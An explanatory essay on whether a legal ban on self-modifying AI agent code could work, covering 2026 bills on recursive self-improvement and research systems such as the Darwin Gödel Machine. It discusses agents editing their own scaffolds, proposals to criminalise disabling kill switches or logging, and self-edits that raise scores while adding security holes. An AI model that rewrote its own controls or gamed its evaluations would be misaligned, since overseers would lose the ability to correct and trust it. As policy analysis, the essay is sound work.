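# Can a ban on self-modifying agent code work if AI coding assistants can rewrite it?

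## What agent scaffolding is and what a ban on it would cover

An AI agent is a trained model joined to ordinary software that lets it act on a computer by opening files, running commands and keeping notes. Some agents can rewrite that software. In the autumn of 2026, several lawmakers and researchers called for bans or limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A coding assistant is a product in which a model writes, runs and corrects software at a user's request. If a ban named particular agent programs, would it work when a coding assistant might produce an equivalent program for anyone who asked?

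Any answer has to start with what sits where inside an agent, because a law can take hold of one part and miss another.

### Weights, scaffold and loop

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. A large language model takes in text, which software has first split into fragments and converted to integers, and outputs a likely continuation. The model cannot open a file. It also retains nothing from one call to the next, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, so the software around it has to store the conversation and resend all of it each time.

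That surrounding software is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It holds the model's instructions, the tools, any memory, the checks, and the code that keeps the agent running.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the invoice page of a small web shop prints the wrong month. The scaffold assembles a prompt from a system prompt (which can run to hundreds of lines and which the user normally never sees), a description of the available tools, and the user's complaint, then sends it to the model. The model outputs only text, in this case a request to search the project for the word "month", written in a format that the system prompt specifies. The scaffold extracts the request, runs the search on the user's machine, adds the results to the stored conversation and sends everything back to the model.

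The model next outputs a request to open one of the files that turned up, and the scaffold opens it and returns the contents. The model then outputs an edit to a line that counts January as month zero. The scaffold writes the edit to disk, perhaps after asking the user's permission. The model's next output is a request to run the shop's tests. One fails because a second function relied on the old way of counting. The scaffold returns the error message, the model outputs another edit, and this time the tests pass. The final output is a couple of sentences about what was wrong. Because it contains no tool request, the scaffold ends the job.

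This cycle is the agent loop. Every choice came from the model's weights, the scaffold carried out every action, and the weights did not change.

Most coding agents offer the model a dozen or more tools, and Willison says the most powerful are those that run arbitrary commands or code. An agent with such a tool can work in any folder it has access to, which may include the one that contains its own source code.

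Willison estimates that a simple agent loop takes a few dozen lines of code on top of an existing model, while a good one takes far more work. Users never notice some of that work. For example, the scaffold resends the entire conversation at every step, and providers charge by the length of the text, so long jobs get expensive. Providers discount text they have just processed, so well-made agents avoid altering the earlier part of a conversation. People who think a ban on agent code is futile will point to how short a simple loop is, while those who think the danger lies in accumulated engineering will point to the work a good one takes.

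### Running an agent, rewriting it, retraining it

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. This notation separates activities that the phrase "self-improving AI" lumps together.

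The invoice job changed the web shop but not θ or Σ. That is what running an agent means, and nearly all users of coding assistants do this nearly all the time.

Now suppose the same agent is told to find and fix a weakness in its own source code. The loop runs as before, with searches, edits and tests, except that the edited files are Σ. When the job ends, someone (or the agent itself) starts the edited version, which gets the next job of the same kind. The weights θ stay fixed, so the agent's successive versions are (θ, Σ₀), (θ, Σ₁), (θ, Σ₂) and so on. This is the kind of self-modification that matters for a ban on agent code, and it is recursive because each improved version carries out the next round.

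Ren and colleagues write the general rule as A_{t+1} = IMPROVE(A_{0:t}; S_t). The next version depends on all the versions so far, A_{0:t}, and on a body of information, S_t, which may include task scores, records of earlier runs, criticism, or the earlier modifications themselves. The rule includes all the versions because some systems keep an archive and return to an older version when newer ones perform poorly. The evaluator, the test or score that determines which changes are kept, enters the rule through S_t. Many of these systems run each candidate on a set of programming tasks, which gets costly, whereas the system that Ren and colleagues built checks only that the new program is valid and runs.

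The boundary between running an agent and rewriting it is somewhat unclear. This definition includes memory in Σ, so an ordinary assistant that saves a note between sessions, such as where a project keeps its tests, has, strictly speaking, changed its own scaffold. A law against agents that alter Σ would cover this kind of note-taking if a court read it literally.

Changing θ, by contrast, takes training, which requires data, a great many calculations and usually specialised hardware. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research field by whether the model or the scaffold changes. It describes model updates as slower and more stable, and scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to undo. The data for retraining can come from examples the model generates, its judgements of its own outputs, or its experience in some environment. An agent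 can write the training code, run the experiments and prepare the data for a successor with weights θ′. Most of the politicians and researchers below mean this loop, in which AI systems help to build the next model, when they talk about recursive self-improvement.

A large training run uses so much computing power that an inspector could in principle count it, but an edit to Σ only changes some text files, and anyone with access to a model can make one. If the model is open-weight, meaning its weights can be downloaded, they don't need to go through its developer. Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical* that on 1 December 2026 Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos unveiled such a model, Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, and invited people to modify it and run it on their own hardware. Anyone who has downloaded a model like that already has θ and needs only Σ.

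Programs that rewrite themselves are also much older than language models. The survey by Ren and colleagues goes back to Douglas Lenat's EURISKO of the early 1980s, which stored its problem-solving rules as code it could edit and test, and relied heavily on its user to remove the bad ones. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite any part of its code once it had a mathematical proof that the rewrite would help. A statute that banned "self-modifying code" without narrowing the term would cover all of these programs.

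### Four ways to get a restricted program back

If a law named a particular agent that edits and reruns its own scaffold, and made it an offence to hold or share that agent, someone could still obtain it in four ways. These differ in how much of the original program the person needs.

**Copying** requires someone who has the original files to share them. The copy matches the banned text exactly or almost exactly, so a hosting site can find it by comparing files.

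**Translation** also starts from the original files and rewrites the program in another programming language. Almost none of the new lines match the old ones, though the design carries over, including how the program divides its work, the order in which it does things, and quite possibly its mistakes. A simple file comparison would miss the relationship, but a person comparing the two side by side would usually see it.

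**Reimplementation from a description** requires only an account of what the program does, such as a manual, a list of features or a research paper. Published work on self-modifying agents often includes such a description. Ren and colleagues, for example, describe their system stage by stage, with equations. In the strict form, called a clean-room rewrite, the people who write the new version have never seen the old one, which matters to lawyers because of copyright. When a model writes the new version, it is hard to confirm that this condition is met, since the original may have been in the model's training data.

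**Writing an equivalent from general knowledge** requires nothing from the original program. Someone asks for a kind of program, such as an agent that improves its own tools, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about software in general. The new program may resemble the banned one only in purpose.

The argument that a ban would be futile concerns translation, reimplementation and writing from general knowledge. Copying is a problem with any forbidden file, such as a pirated film or a leaked document, and coding models add little to it. The other three used to take a skilled programmer's time, and a coding model reduces that time. By how much is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as "equivalent" code. A program that merely runs a loop and edits itself is much easier to produce than one that does so as well as the original.

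These routes also make the ban hard to draft. A ban that identifies a program by its text covers copies and little else. A ban on any program that lets an agent edit and restart its own source code would, in principle, cover all four routes. But it would also cover the coding agent that fixed the invoice page, which could edit and restart its own code if someone opened it in its own folder.

### What the proposals of 2026 target

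A rule against self-improving AI can restrict models, usually by their capabilities; training, by the computing power used; conduct, meaning what companies and their systems may do with a model they already have; or code. The proposals of autumn 2026 use various combinations of the first three.

The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced it on 3 September as "forthcoming legislation" by Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The Senate bill, S. 5493, followed on 23 September, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, on 24 September.

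The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, want to outlaw a level of ability. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. This matters because a model might fall short of the line with a plain scaffold and cross it with a better one. If the futility argument is right that better scaffolds are easy to come by, the phrase would make the model itself illegal, and nobody would need to go after the scaffold. The sponsors' later release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a shorter definition without the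 phrase.

The bill's second element is a pause on developing advanced AI systems. According to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in The Standard, the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the new department had its staff and safety rules. A scaffold involves no training operations, so it can never reach the threshold on its own. Whether editing the scaffold around a covered model would count as modifying the system depends on what "system" means. If it means θ, a self-modifying agent that edits only its scaffold doesn't modify the system and may continue during the pause. If it means the pair (θ, Σ), a company that rewords an instruction file violates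 the pause. Neither reading seems to be what the sponsors intend.

The bill comes closest to addressing self-modifying agents in a list of forbidden traits. Casar drew attention to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. On a press call that Common Dreams covered in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. So the target is still a capacity. Taken literally, though, "modify its own functions" describes any competent coding model with write access to its own scaffold, which includes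 many systems already on sale.

Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate or circumvent the prohibitions, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, meaning the loss of the right to do business. According to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms could apply to people outside any company if they break the law recklessly, and the ban would cover acquiring and distributing a forbidden system as well as developing one. The law could therefore apply to someone who regenerates a program at home, but only if that program is itself a forbidden system.

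The bill was still in committee in early November. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. On 2 December, Sanders again demanded the pause and the ban on the Senate floor.

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, described a narrower prohibition to CNBC on 28 September. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), which relays CNBC's account of Khanna's summary, says his planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without a human. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity. That agency would license training and deployment, and employees who disable safeguards, kill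 switches, logging or containment would face criminal charges.

Khanna targets the model and the conduct of the people around it, but some of the controls he would protect are part of the scaffold. Logging is ordinary software, as are most of the checks on what an agent may do, and the survey by Ren and colleagues lists enforcing constraints among the scaffold's functions. In the notation above, Khanna would forbid an agent to change certain parts of Σ but would leave most of it unrestricted. This rule is much easier to state than a ban on self-modification, and it applies whichever program makes the change, so a regenerated agent that switched off its own logging would still break it. The obstacle is political. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 29 September that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

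Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. BOL News, a Pakistani broadcaster, summarised his position as being that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if that could carry them beyond meaningful human oversight. Such a ban could not be defined by codebase, because it would depend on whether the system runs autonomously. If two laboratories ran the same code but only one had a researcher approve every change, the ban would apply only to the other. Some people who replied to Bengio online doubted that anyone could enforce the ban, since governments would have to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world. Such monitoring is at least conceivable for changes to the model's parameters, θ, but a scaffold that rewrites itself around a finished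 model needs no training cluster that governments could monitor.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, also focuses on conduct. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked states to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, and to invest in hardware that could verify a future international agreement.

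Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams reported that it includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, outside testing with government power to block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic itself has committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on successors, according to Phillips. As described, the waiting period applies to a company's use of new weights, so an agent that kept rewriting its scaffold around last year's model would not trigger it.

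Amodei's critics mostly attacked the outline as too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a given model will pose. That objection would apply even more strongly to a list of banned programs.

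Two bills deal with agents without banning anything. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. George Whitesides's office presented in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would have the government track how capable frontier systems are becoming at AI research. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams described on the day of its introduction, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents.

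None of these proposals, as their sponsors and the press describe them, names a scaffold codebase, so a ban on a particular codebase is still hypothetical. It is a fairly natural case to consider, though, because someone would have to turn a phrase like "modify its own functions" into rules that an inspector can apply. A list of forbidden programs would be quick for an agency to write and for a code-hosting site to follow.

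## The argument that a ban on agent code would be futile

Suppose an agency wrote such a list and put on it an agent that edits and restarts its own scaffold. Hosting sites delete the files. A sceptic would reply that little has changed, because anyone with a coding assistant could have a similar program again by the evening. Set out in steps, the reply goes like this:

1. The working core of a scaffold is short.
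2. Widely available models can write that core on request.
3. Most of an agent's capability comes from the model's weights.
4. So removing a codebase removes little capability.

People who build agents have published most of the pieces of this argument, usually while explaining how agents work and without any law in mind. Willison calls the basic mechanics "surprisingly straightforward". *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial on Educated Guesswork, lists a model, a wrapper and some tools and concludes, "That's all there is." The people who doubted that anyone could enforce Bengio's ban came closer to step 4, but their objection was about training, not scaffolds. The four steps combine these pieces, and the links between them need checking as much as the pieces do.

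Steps 1 to 3 are claims of fact. Step 1 fails if the short programs can do only easy jobs, or if they are short because they rely on other software that a ban could cover. Step 2 fails if models write scaffolds that look right but break in use, or if the capable models refuse to write them and the ones people can download aren't good enough. The closest thing to a test of step 2 came when people had models rewrite OpenClaw and Claude Code, two existing agent programs.

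Step 3 needs a definition before it can be true or false. Neither a model nor a scaffold can do a job alone, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the work each one does, but we can compare the effects of swapping them. If C(θ, Σ) measures how well an agent with model θ and scaffold Σ does on some set of tasks, then step 3 means that replacing a good scaffold with a simple one lowers C much less than replacing a good model with a poor one. It would be false for any kind of work on which the best model in a simple scaffold does much worse than an older model in an elaborate one.

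Step 4 is an inference, and it depends on one difference being small:

loss = C(θ, Σ_banned) − C(θ, Σ_rewritten)

Steps 1 and 2 show only that a rewritten scaffold is easy to get, not that it is as good as the banned one, so the argument needs step 3 to deal with any gap in quality. Step 3 would be unnecessary if models could reproduce a banned scaffold without losing quality, and nobody would need to reproduce one if scaffolds barely mattered.

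### A hundred lines of Python

The main evidence for step 1 is a program called mini-SWE-agent. Its developers, at Princeton and Stanford, had earlier built SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and succeeds only if its change passes all of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers reviewed by hand. The group also built SWE-agent, a coding agent with tools and interfaces designed for the model. In 2025 the SWE-agent team asked: "What if our agent was 100x simpler, and still worked nearly as well?"

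The class that holds mini-SWE-agent's loop is about 100 lines long. The model's only tool is bash, a standard command line. Each command runs separately, no session stays open between commands, and the record of the job is a list that gains one entry at each step. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with a scaffold that it never published. The 65% result surprised the developers, who had by then spent more than a year on the earlier SWE-agent.

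The figure of 100 lines is accurate for the loop but understates the size of the whole program. The developers say that the environment, the connection to the model and the startup script take a bit more. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, put the whole agent at about 9,000 lines, which presumably includes the user interface, the viewer for past runs and support for several kinds of isolated environment. The program also relies on bash, and through bash on all the search, editing and version-control software already on the machine. Such dependence could undermine step 1, but here it supports the sceptic, because a ban on agent code could hardly cover the command line.

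Educated Guesswork's agent is a second case, at under 350 lines of JavaScript, though the blogger admits that it lacks proper error handling. It also illustrates step 3. The blogger ran it with a small model of about 20 billion parameters, gave it one tool to read a thermometer and another to turn on the heating, and asked it to turn on the heat if the room was below 40°C. The model read the temperature, then replied that it couldn't control physical devices. It used the second tool only when the blogger told it to look for the right one. The blogger thinks the same program would "instantly get better" with a smarter model.

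That is roughly what happened with mini-SWE-agent. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in the official run, at 76.8%. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with the same minimal agent, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking of 88 entries by the testing company Vals AI. Over about a year, better models had raised the score by 32 points, while the scaffold had barely grown.

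These later scores deserve much less weight, because the field has retired the benchmark. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because, it says, performance has saturated. OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that it had stopped reporting scores. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In many cases the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

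The audit makes a score of 97% look odd. OpenAI judged about 82 of the 500 problems extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly, yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15. If Vals AI used the same tests, the model passed at least 67 of the flawed problems. Perhaps newer models are better at guessing what a badly written test requires, but it is at least as likely that they had already seen the answers. This matters for step 3 because a model that remembers a fix has less need of good tools for finding the bug. The benchmark therefore probably understates the advantage an elaborate scaffold would have over a bare one on unfamiliar code.

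Direct comparisons of scaffolds give mixed results. On Vals AI's table, Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better with mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. But when the SWE-agent team published its original design in 2024, the special interface scored 10.7 points higher than a plain command line. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help* (2026) contrasts that result with the newer minimal agent. The SWE-agent team now says that more capable models don't need much of that machinery. If so, step 3 was doubtful in 2024 and has become more plausible since, at least for fixing bugs.

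### A loop written in English

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later the head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a project in which an agent runs experiments on a small language model overnight. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the project's 630 lines of code contain the small model and its training process, which the agent edits. People often describe autoresearch as 630 lines of code, which makes it sound like another very short scaffold.

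*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) lists three files that matter. The first prepares the data and measures results, and nobody is supposed to change it. The second is the training code, which the agent may change freely. The third is a page of instructions, which the human edits. None of the three is an agent. Karpathy tells users to open the folder with a coding assistant of their choice, "your Claude/Codex or whatever you want", and ask it to read the instructions.

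The assistant changes the training code, trains the small model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text held back from training. It keeps the change only if the score improves, then starts again. That gives about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. Kahn reports that in one two-day run the agent tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on one of his company's models after 37 experiments overnight.

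An agency that wanted to ban autoresearch would struggle to find the scaffold. Autoresearch consists of a short script for training a small language model, a page of instructions in English, and a coding assistant, which is a mass-market product with many other uses. A ban on self-modifying scaffolds might not apply anyway, because the assistant improves a different, much smaller model and leaves its own weights and scaffold unchanged. Yet autoresearch comes closer than most self-editing agents to the kind of self-improvement that Casar and Bengio want to ban.

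Autoresearch has almost no scaffold of its own because it borrows a large one. The same is true of a technique that the developer Geoffrey Huntley calls Ralph Wiggum. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* prints it as a single line of shell code that repeatedly feeds the same prompt to a coding assistant. Anthropic later built an official version into Claude Code, with limits on how often it repeats. These cases show that a ban would have little to remove, which is enough for a sceptic arguing only against a list of forbidden programs. They are weaker evidence that a capable scaffold is short, because both rely on a larger scaffold written by a company's engineers.

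Autoresearch also offers some support for step 3. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better model designs by running many experiments. Karpathy answered that the older searches were "totally useless by comparison" because his version uses a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. If he is right, the loop of automated experiments had existed for years and the new part was the language model's weights. But he was defending his own project, and Kahn's article gives no side-by-side test.

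### What five thousand lines would cost

Take a scaffold much bigger than the minimal ones, at 5,000 lines. At about 10 tokens a line (tokens are the text fragments by which providers charge), that comes to 50,000 tokens of output. Assume a price of $25 per million output tokens for a leading model:

5,000 × 10 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $1.25

The assumed price hardly matters. At $100 per million, the code would still cost only $5.

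The sum covers only writing out the code, not building and debugging it. In Vals AI's figures for the bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 5 used an average of 1.09 million tokens per task, at a cost of $1.29, though some of the fixes are only a few lines long. It used nearly all those tokens to read code, run things and read the results. If building and debugging the 5,000 lines took as much effort as 100 such tasks, it would cost $129 with Claude Opus 5, or about $10 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored almost as well for 10 cents a task. Debugging might therefore multiply the cost by a hundred and still leave it within a hobbyist's budget.

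Testing costs more, because someone has to run the new scaffold on a decent number of tasks to find out whether it is as good as the banned one. One pass through the 500 problems would cost $645 with Claude Opus 5, or $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A self-modifying agent that tried 50 versions of itself and scored each on the full set would spend about $32,000 with Opus 5. Using fewer tasks would cost less but give noisier results. Everyone who runs that kind of agent pays for testing, whether or not they had to rewrite the code first, and the expense probably keeps out more people than the loss of a code repository would.

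The remaining item, knowing what to ask for, is hard to price. Tan describes Gas Town, a program by Steve Yegge that coordinates 20 to 30 coding agents at once. Yegge had AI agents write its 75,000 lines in 17 days. By the same arithmetic, generating the final text would cost less than $20, but getting there took 2,000 recorded sets of changes. Gas Town was also his fourth such program of 2025, and the one that lasted. Tan is an enthusiast for this way of working, but even he writes that you can't just ask an agent to improve itself, because you first "have to design the arena", meaning the task, the score and the limits within which the agent works. Someone who asks a model for a self-improving agent will probably get a loop that runs, but will then have to decide what counts as an improvement.

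### From a rewritten program to an equal one

The argument is harder to answer when it relies on descriptions of code instead of line counts. A skilled person can usually describe a design in far less space than its code takes up, and a capable model may need only the description. Janakiram MSV, a technology analyst, named Karpathy's method "the Karpathy Loop" and described it as an agent with one file it may change, one score a program can check, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Kahn repeated this in Fortune, so the method would still be in print if an agency had the repository deleted. Karpathy claims that the same loop will work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, which would mean the description isn't tied to his files or even to training language models.

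If a scaffold was public before a model was trained, the model may not even need the description to reproduce it. In OpenAI's audit, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a task and produced the exact rule that the original programmers had written to fix it, along with the line numbers where it belonged. Models may have memorized parts of well-known agent programs in the same way, and a ban would not remove those copies from weights that already contain them. However, OpenAI's examples were all short fixes in widely discussed projects, so they don't show that a model can recall a whole working program.

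The weakest step is the last one, from "can be rewritten" to "no capability is lost". Mini-SWE-agent scores 65% against 70% for Anthropic's unpublished scaffold, which is nearly a tie on single tasks, but the relative gap grows when tasks depend on each other. If a job consists of ten tasks of that difficulty, one failure spoils it, and failures are independent, the better scaffold would finish 0.70¹⁰ of such jobs, or 2.8%, and the simpler one 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%, about half as many. Self-modification works this way if each version has to build the next, although a system with an archive of earlier versions can recover from a failure.

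The benchmark is also a poor guide to long jobs. Of its 500 problems, 455 are rated at less than an hour and only three at more than four hours. Each task starts from scratch, so the benchmark doesn't reward a scaffold for remembering earlier mistakes, which is partly why the developers of mini-SWE-agent left memory out. But a self-modifying agent is only worth running if something carries over from one round to the next.

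A rewrite may lose exactly what carries over. Suppose the banned agent has gone through 50 rounds of testing and keeping changes. In the earlier notation it is (θ, Σ₅₀), while a model working from a general description produces something like (θ, Σ₀). To close the gap, the new owner has to repeat the 50 rounds or find out what the agent discovered in them. With autoresearch, finding out is easy. Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments labels the 15 changes that the agent kept, mostly in a few words, such as halving the amount of data in each training step. Anyone can read the list and apply it. A scaffold whose advantage came from a handful of such discoveries would survive a ban as long as somebody remembered them. If the advantage came from thousands of small repairs recorded only in code, a description would bring back much less of it.

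## The reply that the danger lies in particular techniques

Someone could accept the whole futility argument and still want a ban on the procedure rather than on particular files. Suppose two programs share no code, but each lets an agent rewrite its own scaffold, checks the new version and starts the next round from whatever it kept. If this sort of self-improvement is dangerous, the danger comes from the procedure, which is the same in both programs. A law that named the procedure would survive the sceptic's objection because it would apply to the original program, a translation into another programming language and any new version written by a coding assistant, so an offender would gain nothing by regenerating the code. Such a law would resemble a patent, which can cover a method no matter who writes the code, more than copyright, which protects a program's text.

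The reply works only if the gains come from the procedure, rather than from the starting code or the model, and the procedure is definite enough for a legislature to name. Researchers have published at least six such procedures since the spring of 2025.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, set out the procedure that most of the later systems modify. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine depended on proofs that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible in practice, because a change that sounds useful, such as a new testing tool, may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another. They replaced the proof with a trial. Their system keeps an archive of agent versions, which grows like this:

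```
archive = [first_agent]
repeat 80 times:
    parent  = pick(archive)               # high score, few children
    feature = diagnose(parent.test_logs)  # propose one change
    child   = parent edits a copy of its own code to add feature
    score   = test(child)                 # programming problems
    if child runs and can still edit code:
        archive.add(child, score)
```

The choice of parent is partly random. An agent's chance of being chosen rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so an agent that scores 40% and has no children may be chosen before one that scores 50% and has six. No agent's chance drops to zero. A model then reads the parent's test records and proposes one feature to add. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task, except that the code it must change is its own.

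Each child first attempts 10 problems, which test whether it can still edit code. The system drops any child that can't, since it could never produce children of its own, and gives the rest another 50. A child that solves over 40% and ranks among the top two gets 140 more.

The first agent had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or replace a whole file. The model had to output all 2,000 lines of a file to correct one of them. Over 80 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The system added an editor that could show a range of lines and replace a single passage, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced, and worse than the leading closed ones.

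Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises while Claude still edited the agent's code, and the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises that the search used to rank its agents. Several points of the apparent gain on those 50 therefore came from luck or from adapting to them.

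The best evidence for the reply comes from two restricted versions of the system. In one, the first agent made all the modifications to later agents, so its descendants got better at fixing bugs but never modified an agent themselves. Scores rose early and soon flattened. The other kept no archive and always edited its latest working version, so a bad edit made later progress harder. The full procedure outperformed both. All three started from the same agent, so the differences come from the procedure.

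The archive mattered because progress wasn't steady. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues also worry that when benchmark scores alone steer the process, an edit may raise the score while introducing a security hole, and that successive rounds could amplify the problem. They add that the code may become too complex for people to follow. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and found no harmful behaviour. The reply's point is that these worries apply equally to any other program that selects its own changes by score.

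The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If all 80 child agents had passed the first check, testing them would have taken 4,800 problem attempts, plus another 140 for each leading agent.

### Other choices at each step

The related systems keep the general loop and alter how it picks a parent, diagnoses faults or tests a child.

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, there is no lottery over parents. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always let the best version so far do the next round of editing, and "best" takes account of money and time:

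U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)

The formula caps cost and time at those limits, and a problem loses half its credit if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solves 50% of problems at $2 and 120 seconds each scores 0.60. One that solves 55% at $4 and 180 seconds each scores about 0.53, so the first agent does the editing even though it solves fewer problems.

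SICA started from a fairly elaborate agent, with specialised sub-agents and a second model that watched for loops and could stop a stuck agent. It ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for some reasoning. Over 15 rounds its score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, with scores of 44%, 27% and 53% in consecutive rounds. Some of that variation is chance, because a score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven points.

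The average cost per problem stayed between $1.58 and $2.70 across 16 versions, each tested on at least 100 problems, so testing alone must have cost more than $2,500. The agent improved very little when Robeyns and colleagues tried it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, on which o3-mini alone already scored 87% and 79%. This is an early sign that there is a limit to how much a scaffold can add to a model whose weights are fixed.

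The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), chooses which agent to edit by how well each agent's descendants have done. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system counts the problems solved and failed by each agent and all its descendants, then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the resulting success rate. It edits the agent with the highest draw.

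Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 problems and its two children solved 2 and 3 of 10. Agent B solved only 4 of 10, but its children solved 7 and 8. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A. Its successor counts the whole family's results, 11 of 30 for A and 19 of 30 for B, and would usually choose B, because an agent can be good at fixing bugs but poor at producing better agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the successor's inventors proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this family-wide measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. In practice the system has only a noisy estimate of it.

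The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps this way of choosing but changes how failures are diagnosed. Earlier systems showed the editing agent one failure at a time, and one failure has many possible explanations. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of comparison. The first compares an agent's records on different tasks. If it failed a Go exercise and a Rust exercise, and both times stopped without running the tests, the fault probably lies in the scaffold and has little to do with either language. The second compares the records of agents from different branches of the archive on the same task, so a success on one branch can show what the other lacks. The agent gets no code from the other branch and has to build the missing habit into its own code.

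Liu and colleagues also prove that comparing failures helps, in a simplified model where a task succeeds only if every part of the scaffold that it needs is sound. If a task needs six parts and fails because one is faulty, any of the six could be the cause. If a second task shares only two of those parts and fails for the same reason, the fault must be in one of those two. The proof assumes that the failures share a cause, which an editing agent can't be sure of. The measured gain was still the largest of the group, with a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rising from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot.

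In all of these systems, a person wrote at least some of the rules by which the agent improves itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, follows fixed, handwritten instructions to get from test records to a proposed feature. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that step part of the program that the agent can edit. One part of the program does the tasks, another modifies agents, and both can be changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on its tests measuring the same skill that self-editing needs. That holds for programming, but an agent that got better at marking essays would be no better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* is an awkward case for a ban on techniques, because a law that listed the steps of a method would apply to a system that can rewrite those steps.

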